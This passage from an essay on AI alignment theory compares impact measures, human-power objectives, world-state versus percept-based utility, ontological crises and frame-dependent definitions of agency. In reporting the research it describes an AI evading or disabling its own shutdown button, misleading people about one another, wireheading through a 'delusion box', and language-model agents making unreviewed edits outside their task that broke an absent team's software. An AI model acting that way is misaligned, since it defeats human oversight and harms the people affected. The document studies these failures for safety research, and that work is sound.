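Vases do exist, but an owner's idea of her vase can fail in a similar way. Suppose that an aunt broke the grandmother's vase years ago and secretly replaced it with a copy. If the robot breaks the copy, the owner will believe that she has lost an heirloom. A system that knew about the aunt would have to decide whether the owner cares about this object or about one that no longer exists. (Finding what in the world someone's concepts refer to is known as the pointers problem, and it affects world-state objectives too.)

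Klassen and colleagues, like Heitzig and Potham, effectively choose actual utility, so a person's false belief that they are better off does not raise the score in either approach. In the kitchen example, the human's beliefs help predict what the human will do, but the robot's reward depends on what actually happens to them. Heitzig and Potham separately calculate what a person expects to achieve and what the robot estimates that person would achieve, and they base power on the robot's estimate.

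A false belief can still raise the measure by changing what people do. Heitzig and Potham admit that their robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. For instance, two neighbours might lend out their tools only because each wrongly thinks the other already does. So measuring actual utility removes one incentive to deceive but leaves another. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty on the gap between what people expect of each other and what they do.

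Both proposals also assume away the question about ghosts, because they define rewards and goals on states that the robot's model already contains. Turner replied to Wentworth that ideas about agency were not yet precise enough to make human attainable utility an explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid this problem by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people, so that the system would not interfere with them or make a special effort to help them.

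### Value-independence, safety and usefulness

Turner had another reason for using the agent's own attainable utility. If a penalty counts any change in what humans can attain, a system can hardly help anyone, because helping people changes what they can attain. A robot that gave the owner a repair tool would be penalized. One early critic of AUP made this objection, and thought AUP would have the same problem to the extent that the agent's abilities resembled ours.

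Counting only losses avoids the objection in its simplest form. In one variant, *Be Considerate* replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the state at the start. The robot then loses reward for making things worse than they were, and its reward doesn't change if it makes them better. Turner and colleagues rejected a losses-only penalty for AUP because it would let an agent evade shutdown without penalty. A measure of the owner's options might penalize this, since she could no longer switch the robot off, but keeping the robot's help might offset that loss. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot might even disable its own pause button if it believed it greatly empowered people.

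The critic also argued more broadly that three properties are hard to combine in any impact measure: not depending on anyone's values, preventing every catastrophic plan, and leaving the system able to do something useful. Any two are easy to combine. A penalty that always exceeds the permitted maximum doesn't depend on anyone's values and prevents every catastrophe, but it also stops the system from ever acting. Removing the penalty makes the system useful but unsafe. Combining all three is hard because the measure must allow large changes that people want while blocking large changes that they don't, which seems to require information about what they want. For example, a low-impact system might not deflect an approaching asteroid, even if it knew that people wanted it to.

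The critic did not claim to have proved this, and Turner thought it premature to conclude that no measure could work. He said it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it", and that he had worked on AUP for only two months. He also argued that AUP was already sensitive to human approval. People are more likely to switch off a system whose action they dislike, and being switched off reduces what it can attain. AUP therefore penalises such actions more heavily, without any model of human values.

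The critic replied that the more AUP relied on approval, the less value-independent it was. Turner answered that it still needed no value-learning input. Both points seem right. The formula contains no human values, but if people's values changed and they began to switch the system off for different reasons, its penalties would change too. The measure is therefore interest-dependent by the test used for the vase. Its penalties respond to people's values only if people notice what the system is doing and can still stop it.

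In a later discussion, Turner separated two purposes of impact measures. The first is to stop an advanced AI from gaining catastrophic power, which he thought a measure could do without knowing what people value. The second is to avoid particular kinds of damage, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons, and he accepted that a full solution to this would need such knowledge. He also pointed out that a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect the system's own attainable utility. If he is right, the three properties may be compatible for the worst disasters, where nearly everyone loses nearly everything, even though they conflict for smaller harms such as a broken vase.

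### When people disagree

A measure of what happens to people also needs a rule for combining the effects on different people. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden whose owner gets very upset if anyone walks through it. A robot with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the garden, while one with a coefficient of 1 goes around it. With a coefficient of 10, the robot spends 50 points building a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

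Their formula can combine the effects on different people in several ways. In another example, each agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next. A robot that maximises the average leaves the doll close to most of the others, while one that considers the worst case leaves it where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. With the losses-only variant, the robot does not move the doll, because moving it would give one agent a longer walk.

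The researchers allow the value functions to represent either different people or different guesses about one person. Suppose half of the probability is on loving the vase and half on not caring about it. Because the measure averages over the value functions, the robot's reward is the same whether it is unsure if one owner loves the vase or certain that one person loves it and another doesn't care. Many people would treat these cases differently, and accept a gamble on one person's behalf that they would not accept if it meant sacrificing one person to another.

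Alamdari and colleagues also note that people's rewards may be on very different scales. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, though the grandmother's vase then counts for no more than any other goal on the list. To combine power across people, they add up −2^(−W) for each person, where W is that person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each contribute −½ − ½ = −1. If one of them loses their last choice between two options and drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes −1, so the total is below −1 however much power the other gains. Heitzig and Potham also require anonymity, meaning that only the distribution of power matters, not who has it.

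*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system does from how much each person cares about it. The paper describes the system's choices with a list of features and defines its impact as the vector of average differences in those features between its choices and those of a system that picks at random between two options. A person's welfare is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by the value that person places on the feature.

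Suppose the features are vases kept and minutes saved, and the impact is (−1, 2). The vase's owner values them at 5 and 1, so her welfare is −5 + 2 = −3. A neighbour waiting for the box values them at 1 and 3, so his is −1 + 6 = 5. With equal weights, the average is 1, and the system does better than random choice. If the owner has three times the neighbour's weight, the average is −1, and the system does worse. People can therefore agree on the impact vector and still disagree about whether the system should be used.

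The vector is still concept-dependent, because a list of features that omitted vases would leave out the owner's main concern. The method also assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up people's utilities by citing the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under standard axioms of expected utility, if society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, though the theorem does not specify the weights.

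People who know that their answers affect the result also have a reason to exaggerate. One remedy is to hold a separate vote on each choice and count only which option each person prefers. The owner then gains nothing by overstating her attachment to the vase, but her real attachment counts no more than a mild preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. A limit of −2 would rule out the system in the example, even with equal weights.

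### Harm to an absent team

Some of the people affected are not there to vote or complain. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents with separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned. It was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the researchers had made the reviewer unavailable. The owner often made the change anyway, without review and outside its own task, which the researchers call a favour. Some favours broke an absent team's software, and that team could neither act nor send messages.

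The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them. By default, the agents did not know about the harm and were not rewarded for avoiding it. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers penalised harmful favours, citing the side-effect penalties proposed by Amodei and colleagues. This experiment used one model and ran 20 sequences of ten tasks under each condition. In every task, the obvious way to make the requested change would break something, but there was also a safe way.

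The penalty reduced the share of completed favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks with a completed favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agent's success rate fell by the same amount. Over 200 tasks, that works out to a fall in harmful favours from 68 to 34 and a rise in harmless ones from 87 to 107. The agents therefore became slightly less helpful but switched to safer ways of helping.

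Reporting the damage afterwards worked about as well and did not make the agents help less. When an automatic check reported which of the agents' edits had broken the absent team's tests, 20.7% of favours did harm, and agents completed favours in 87% of tasks. Both methods relied on tests that already specified what the absent team needed. A safe alternative always existed, so the agents never had to choose between the requester's interests and the absent team's.

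## Objectives over world states and the model they are written in

An impact measure accompanies a goal, and that goal also has to be written in some description of the world. Some researchers proposed defining goals on the world instead of on the agent's observations, to remove the incentive for agents to fool themselves. But an agent has access to the world only through a model, which can be wrong or change.

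### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a general form of the problem of the cleaning robot that switches off its camera. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the environment's output before the agent observes the result. The first program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows an intact vase.

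They compared four idealised agents. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent can never earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

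P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent would earn 0.5 on average without the box, the threshold is two-thirds. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be confident enough.

The goal-seeking agent's goal is a function of its observations, so it uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It seeks observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns little about the outside world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. The knowledge-seeking agent would be little help to the vase's owner, since it might learn more by breaking the vase.

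### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that, to avoid deluding itself, an AI agent should infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard drew the idea from how people avoid self-delusion. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he used a mental model built from earlier observations to judge that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film could change what he saw that evening, but it would only update his model of make-believe worlds.

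In one of his two examples, the agent's sensor shows it a bit that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the bit's next value. It can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The agent could overwrite its sensor reading, but doing so permanently would make it lose track of the bit and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

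Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Both examples also reward the agent for guessing correctly, which makes information directly useful. He notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing.

A robot whose goal is to keep a vase intact gains nothing by taping a photograph over its lens. Its model includes the photograph, so the probability it assigns to the vase being intact does not rise. It loses something only if it could have acted on what it would have seen.

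*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on an inner state that the delusion does not affect. (Hibbard told the researchers that his own functions were different in spirit.) The paper distinguishes this from the problem of an agent that is still learning which utility function it should have, and might use self-delusion to shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy.

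The remedy also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a pistol on a table. If he modelled it as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Another difficulty is that the designer must write the objective before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that the designer write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and that the agent search its model for structures that match "John Smith" and "healthy". The agent may find no match or several, and the match may change as it learns more. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but he accepts that the method would fail in an arbitrary environment.

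### The reply that an agent has only its percepts

Hibbard concedes that no agent can calculate utility from the actual state of its environment. Some people conclude that objectives about the world are an illusion. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets out one argument for this view: the outside world affects a person's decisions only through the state of their mind, so people can choose only between experiences they anticipate. On this view, a utility function could measure pleasure minus pain, but not the number of living humans.

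This argument confuses what a decision depends on with what the decision is about. Hibbard's thoughts about his dogs were in his head, but they were about the actual dogs in the kitchen.

A computational version of the objection is harder to answer. Apart from what its designers built in, an agent knows only what it learns through its sensors, including any that monitor its internal state. If its objective refers to the world, it must first infer the state of the world from its sensor readings. Any world-state objective it can calculate is therefore a function of its percepts.

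The formal version divides the variables in the agent's model into observations X_O, actions X_A and latent variables X_L. Let u(X) be a utility function on all of them. Now define

u′(X_O, X_A) = E[u(X) | X_O, X_A]

The right-hand side is the average value of u over the latent variables, weighted by their probabilities given what the agent has observed and done. An agent that maximises the expected value of u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected value of u, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging in one. Hibbard's formula already has this form. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a model-based utility function must be a function of the agent's entire history, because the model is a function of that history.

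Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vase has an 80% chance of being intact and that an intact vase is worth 10 to the robot. The camera is right 95% of the time, but it always shows an intact vase if the robot tapes a photograph of one over the lens.

| What the robot did and saw | Probability that the vase is intact | u′ |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph, camera shows an intact vase | 0.987 | 9.87 |
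| No photograph, camera shows a broken vase | 0.174 | 1.74 |
| Photograph, camera shows an intact vase | 0.8 | 8 |

Without the photograph, the robot sees an intact vase 77% of the time and a broken one 23% of the time, so it expects 0.77 × 9.87 + 0.23 × 1.74 = 8. With the photograph it also expects 8, so it has no reason to use the tape. If it could repair a broken vase, it would do better without the photograph, because it would know when to make the repair.

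By contrast, if the objective is "the camera shows an intact vase" and meeting it is worth 10, the robot expects 7.7 without the photograph and 10 with it. Both this objective and u′ are functions of percepts and actions, but only this one rewards delusion. u′ assigns different values to the same image depending on whether the robot taped the lens, which is possible only because the robot's model of cameras and vases is built into u′. Hibbard also insisted that utility depend on actions as well as observations, so that the agent can account for having blinded itself.

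Given this equivalence, nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether its preferences concern latent variables or observations. Even so, a designer may not be able to replace a goal about the vase with a simple goal about the camera.

### When the model or the sensors change

The proof also assumes that the model stays fixed. Suppose an engineer discovers that the camera always shows an intact vase, even without the photograph, and corrects the robot's model. Under u, the robot recalculates and values an intact image at 8, because the image now carries no information. If the designer had stored u′ as a table of numbers, the robot would still value the image at 9.87. If the designer adds a second camera, the old table has no entries for its images, whereas u needs no change.

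An ideal agent could avoid some of these differences. If its initial beliefs covered every possible camera fault, and it learned of a fault through its sensors, u′ defined over complete histories would give the right value. The two objectives give different values when someone changes the model or sensors in a way those beliefs did not cover, or copies the objective into another machine. A designer who expects to upgrade the robot therefore has a practical reason to use u rather than u′.

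By the earlier test, u′ is position-dependent because its values change with the location and reliability of the robot's camera. The robot's estimate of u will always be position-dependent too, but u itself is not.

### Complete worlds or events

If the designer writes u, she has to decide what it is a function of. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes a common assumption he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a possible physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns a number to each world. Demski identifies this starting point with Nagel's view from nowhere. If the basic description mentions only particles, the utility function has to contain its own method for detecting vases.

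Reductive utility also requires the function to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its value for any world to any desired accuracy. This rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. In a world of endless zeros, a program that searches for the 1 never stops, so it never returns −10.

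Demski's alternative is subjective utility, which starts from what an agent can think about. The agent assigns values directly to events, such as "the vase is intact", and treats tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks. A complete world would be an event specific enough to settle every question, but the theory doesn't require such an event to exist. Demski takes this approach from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

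Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the main rule. If an event A can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, then

U(A) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / P(A)

Let A be "the robot crosses the room", to which the vase's owner assigns a probability of 0.6. She assigns 0.54 to the outcome where the robot crosses and the vase survives, which she values at 10, and 0.06 to the outcome where the robot crosses and the vase breaks, which she values at −30. The value of A is then (0.54 × 10 − 0.06 × 30) / 0.6 = 6.

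The −30 is also an average. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.02 to a break she can mend, valued at −10, and 0.04 to one she cannot, valued at −40. Then (−0.02 × 10 − 0.04 × 40) / 0.06 = −30. She could divide these events further, and in Bolker's version she could keep dividing them without end. Broome's example is a swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of getting cramp depends on the chance of drowning.

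The value of an event therefore depends on beliefs as well as wants. If the owner hears about a better glue, she might assign probability 0.05 to a break she can mend and 0.01 to one she can't. The value of "the vase breaks" then rises from −30 to −15, although her wants haven't changed. Starting from the agent's own events requires no complete physical description, but it makes the values position-dependent, because they vary with the agent's beliefs.

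The averaging rule also has an advantage over the impact measures that count states, though this comparison is an inference. Relative reachability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 when the designer distinguished nine orientations of the intact vase. Under the averaging rule, splitting "the vase is intact" into nine orientations does not change its value, provided that their probabilities add up to the original probability, because the rule weights the value of each orientation by its probability.

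### The published review

A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that ontology is a real problem for utility functions, because an agent's understanding of physics may change, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how observations change the values of those propositions. The reviewer also saw no need to give up utility functions, because a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the ontology problem while keeping them.

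The review also disputed the treatment of the button. Demski had observed that an agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day. The reviewer imagined choosing a computer program at random and pressing the button on the day the program halts, if it ever does. Anyone can simulate what happens on a given day, but no program can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. Switching from worlds to events therefore doesn't always make the calculation possible.

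Demski later acknowledged that he had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy. A designer can accept utilities over complete worlds without requiring them to be computable. The reviewer's point about language seems more serious for a robot. With subjective utility, an objective can mention vases directly, but the designer still has to work out how the robot should recognise one and what should happen if its next model has no such concept.

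### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when an AI tries to help a person whose model differs from its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) extends his point about the believer in ghosts to ordinary values. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and they infer these from sense data, so their values are functions of latent variables in their models of the world. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have a happy life, even if they will never find out whether the friend does.

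Relying on people's own estimates can go wrong even if nobody is deceived. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks a person to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks worlds low when their pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in the others. The AI may then learn to keep genocides out of the news.

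The input to a person's values cannot be the complete physical state, since people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model may make poor predictions, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not appear there.

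People's behavior does not fully reveal what they value. Wentworth notes that his choices cannot reveal how much he values the happiness of people he will never affect. The equivalence of u and u′ also suggests that even a perfect record of how the owner behaves, given what she sees, would reveal at most her u′, but a robot with different sensors and abilities needs her u.

Even with a language model, the designer can't specify the objective just by using the word "vase". The system may represent quite well what the owner means, but the designer still has to make the objective refer to that meaning, and the system's concept might differ from the owner's in a detail she cares about.

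*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a more realistic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI might model all the links between these problems and have no single variable for depression. It should not then convince people that depression has been cured, and it would be less effective if it adopted the cruder human model.

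Wentworth had suggested translating between the two models. Demski doubts this is quite the right aim, because there may be no good translation, and he would rather the AI failed gracefully than used the best of several bad ones. He proposes that the AI use models that people themselves believe track what they care about. A patient might trust a distinguished psychiatrist's judgement of their depression more than their own. Similarly, the vase's owner might accept an expert's verdict on whether it is her grandmother's. She still decides which expert to trust, so the standard of accuracy depends on her point of view.

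### De Blanc's corridor

The problem can also arise within a single agent. When an agent replaces its ontology, its old goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what the goal now means.

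An objective defined on percepts would avoid the crisis, because the possible percepts stay the same. De Blanc rejected this solution for much the same reason as Hibbard. Designers care about changes in the environment, and an agent may manipulate any signal used as a proxy for those changes.

His method searches for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent then gives each new state the average value of the old utility function U over the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, a program also searches for a map in the opposite direction and tests how well each model can simulate the other. For instance, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back. The translated result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

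In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the best map that his program found in ten runs, with probabilities rounded as in the paper. The last two columns show the translations of de Blanc's goal and of a second goal, standing in old location 3, which is added here for comparison.

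| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Value if the goal was old 4 | Value if the goal was old 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should go to location 5, the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second goal is harder to translate because location 3 in the old corridor was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are different places in the new one. Under the map, the agent should go to the second from the right. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent to stand next to the right-hand end, but wrong if she wanted it to stand three places from the left. The old goal didn't distinguish between these wishes because location 3 satisfied both.

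De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it uses them to link the two models, so the translation depends on what this particular agent can see and do.

The map is designed to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. This would be a problem for the owner whose aunt replaced the heirloom with a copy. If the original still exists, and the two vases look the same to the robot and respond the same way to everything it does, the method gives no way to tell which vase in the new model is the heirloom.

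### Which kinds of dependence a world-state objective can lose

A world-state objective can be made less dependent on position than the other kinds. Whether "the vase is intact" is true doesn't depend on whether the robot is at the door or the window, and the sentence means the same thing after an engineer changes the camera. The robot's choices still depend on its beliefs. The designer also has to pick out one particular vase, and Moore accepts that this requires a point of view.

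Coherent probabilities also remove some of the dependence on the designer's concepts, because the value of an intact vase then doesn't depend on how many orientations the designer lists. But the model must still contain something that corresponds to vases. Wentworth thinks such a counterpart is likely to exist for some concepts. Even an alien might recognise trees as a repeated pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. An objective about trees should therefore survive a change of model better than one about ghosts. This view resembles Williams's hope that different investigators would converge, and Wentworth later tried to make such convergence precise in work on natural latents.

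Interest-dependence is less straightforward. If the designer fixes the objective "keep the vase intact", its score stays the same after the owner stops caring, so by the earlier test it is not interest-dependent. But the score stays the same only because the objective preserves a choice that somebody made when they did care. When a new model contains two successors to an old concept, as with location 3, the fixed objective no longer determines what to do. The designer can choose between them using a structural rule or by asking which one the owner cares about. Asking the owner makes the objective depend on someone's interests again.

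## Identifying the agent in a description that has no point of view

AUP and relative reachability both score what the acting system can still do, so a designer who uses them has to specify which part of the world is the acting system. Suppose she has a complete physical description of the living room. It includes every particle in the robot's wheels, arm and processor, but nothing in it marks where the robot ends or labels the robot as the thing that acts.

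*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* mentions that people who think the facts about the world are basically physical can still have separate beliefs about where they are in it. Perry's shopper lacked a belief of this kind, and the robot would need one in addition to the description in order to act. But an agent can use such a belief only to identify which agent it is, so somebody must already have divided the world into agents and everything else.

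### The Cartesian boundary

Reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and that the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. Researchers call the line between them a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who thought that mind and matter were separate substances.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses the boundary between agent and environment to sort objectives by what they assign value to. An objective can assign value to actions or observations, which cross the boundary, to environment states, which lie outside it, or to internal states, such as memories, which lie inside it.

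| What the objective values | Example from the post | A version for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | A machine that maximises paperclips | The vase is intact |
| Observations | A bot that builds itself a perfect virtual reality | The camera shows an intact vase |
| Internal states | A bot that cares only about being happy | The robot believes that the vase is intact |
| Actions | A bot that only wants to twitch | The robot never swings its arm |

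An objective can depend on both environment states and actions, as when a person wants the best outcome for everyone but refuses to lie to get it.

A world-state objective belongs in the top row. AUP's penalty is harder to place because it depends on both the state of the environment and the actions available to the agent, and the agent's boundary determines which actions count as its own. Suppose the vase's owner has the repair tool and will neither lend it to the robot nor use it when the robot asks. In the room with four states, breaking the vase scores 0.5 under relative reachability if the boundary surrounds the robot alone. If the designer treats the robot and the owner as one agent, the score is zero because the pair can still reach all four states. The score therefore depends on what the designer counts as one agent, which is a form of concept-dependence.

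Behaviour alone usually doesn't reveal which kind of objective an agent has, as the equivalence of u and u′ showed. The post suggests choosing the simplest explanation. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation, it is simpler to suppose that she cares about the real world than that she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes observing herself enter a simulation. Behaviour settles the matter only in special cases. For example, if the environment is a single switch, and an optimal agent flips it at every step when it could leave it alone, the agent cannot value only the switch's position.

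The post also concedes that the boundary between agent and environment is a feature of our descriptions, not of the world itself, and that an intelligent agent might discover this. People kept acting after they learned that they were made of atoms, so an AI system might too. But an agent that came to think of itself as the whole universe would no longer distinguish its internal states from the environment's, so a rule about its own workings would become a goal for the world.

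### Abel and colleagues' four commitments

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of four choices people make when they call something an agent. They start from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, and claim that each part of it requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

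The definition requires individuality, so applying it means committing to a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as an object in their hand, depending on what they are doing. Software has the same ambiguity. If a neural network chooses a program's actions, the agent could be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

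An agent must also be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from outside the wall, whereas a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Identifying the source of an action requires a causal model, and someone has to choose that model's variables.

The third property is normativity, which means having goals. Almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises formally in work on inferring goals from behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett,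 is to ask whether it is useful to explain the system by its goals.

Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour to what happens. A robot that always turns left when it sees a vase and right when it sees a box seems adaptive because it responds to its surroundings, but it also seems fixed because it follows the same rule forever. Whether it counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour the observer has decided to count.

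Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They say their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their supporting claims are also more limited than the conclusion. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. Every reasonable frame could still agree on clear cases, such as a person and a rock. They call the choice of commitments arbitrary, but also suggest comparing frames by how well they predict and explain, which would make some frames better than others.

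In the terms used for impact measures, most of this is concept-dependence. An engineer in another city who adopted the same boundary, variables and criteria would reach the same verdict about the robot, so the verdict is not position-dependent. Dennett's principle may bring in interests, because an explanation that is useful to a repairer may be useless to a judge. Statements that mention their frame can also simply be added together, so one absolute description can include both "the robot is an agent under frame A" and "it is not an agent under frame B". As with the counts of pixels and objects, that description doesn't determine which frame the designer should use.

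### A causal test, relative to a choice of variables

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment to determine whether a system is an agent. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its choices would change what it chooses.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

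0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Suppose a mouse has a 0.3 chance of getting cheese if it tries to go left, and a higher chance if it tries to go right. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities and lets the mouse learn about the change, the mouse starts going left. If the experimenter instead makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it learns to aim left to end up on the right. The mouse passes the test for being an agent because its rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it won't adapt if somebody widens the pipe.

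A further experiment separates the mouse's goals from its means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

The test gives some surprising results. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is likewise an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. If a manufacturer trained the robot to drive straight across the room and then froze its policy, the robot alone would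 not count as an agent, but it would still break the vase. A designer should therefore not use the test to decide which machines need an impact penalty.

The results also depend on the variables in the model. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) predicts rewards and another (the actor) chooses actions that the critic rates highly. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, and describe a choice of variables as a frame for modelling a system.

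*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies another choice, which is whether to include mechanism variables in the model. Kenton and colleagues distinguish these variables, such as the probability that the cheese is on the right, from ordinary ones, such as where the cheese is today. They don't define what makes something a mechanism, and a modeller can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, but their procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this problem by using only ordinary causal models.

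Even so, this kind of relativity is limited, because once the modeller has chosen the variables and said how to intervene on them, she cannot choose whether the mouse adapts. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

### Kagan and colleagues' objection

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They want a criterion based on a system's internal workings, and sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to each input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule. Class III systems change their rule through their own activity.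 Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

The objection wrongly assumes that a property relative to a frame can't belong to the system. A car can be moving at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road and stationary relative to its driver, and anyone can check both facts about the car. Moore would also say that the dependence lies in how people represent the car, and deny that there is a special class of perspectival facts about it. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. Until somebody supplies them, Kagan and colleagues can fairly call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they haven't shown that agency can be measured without one.

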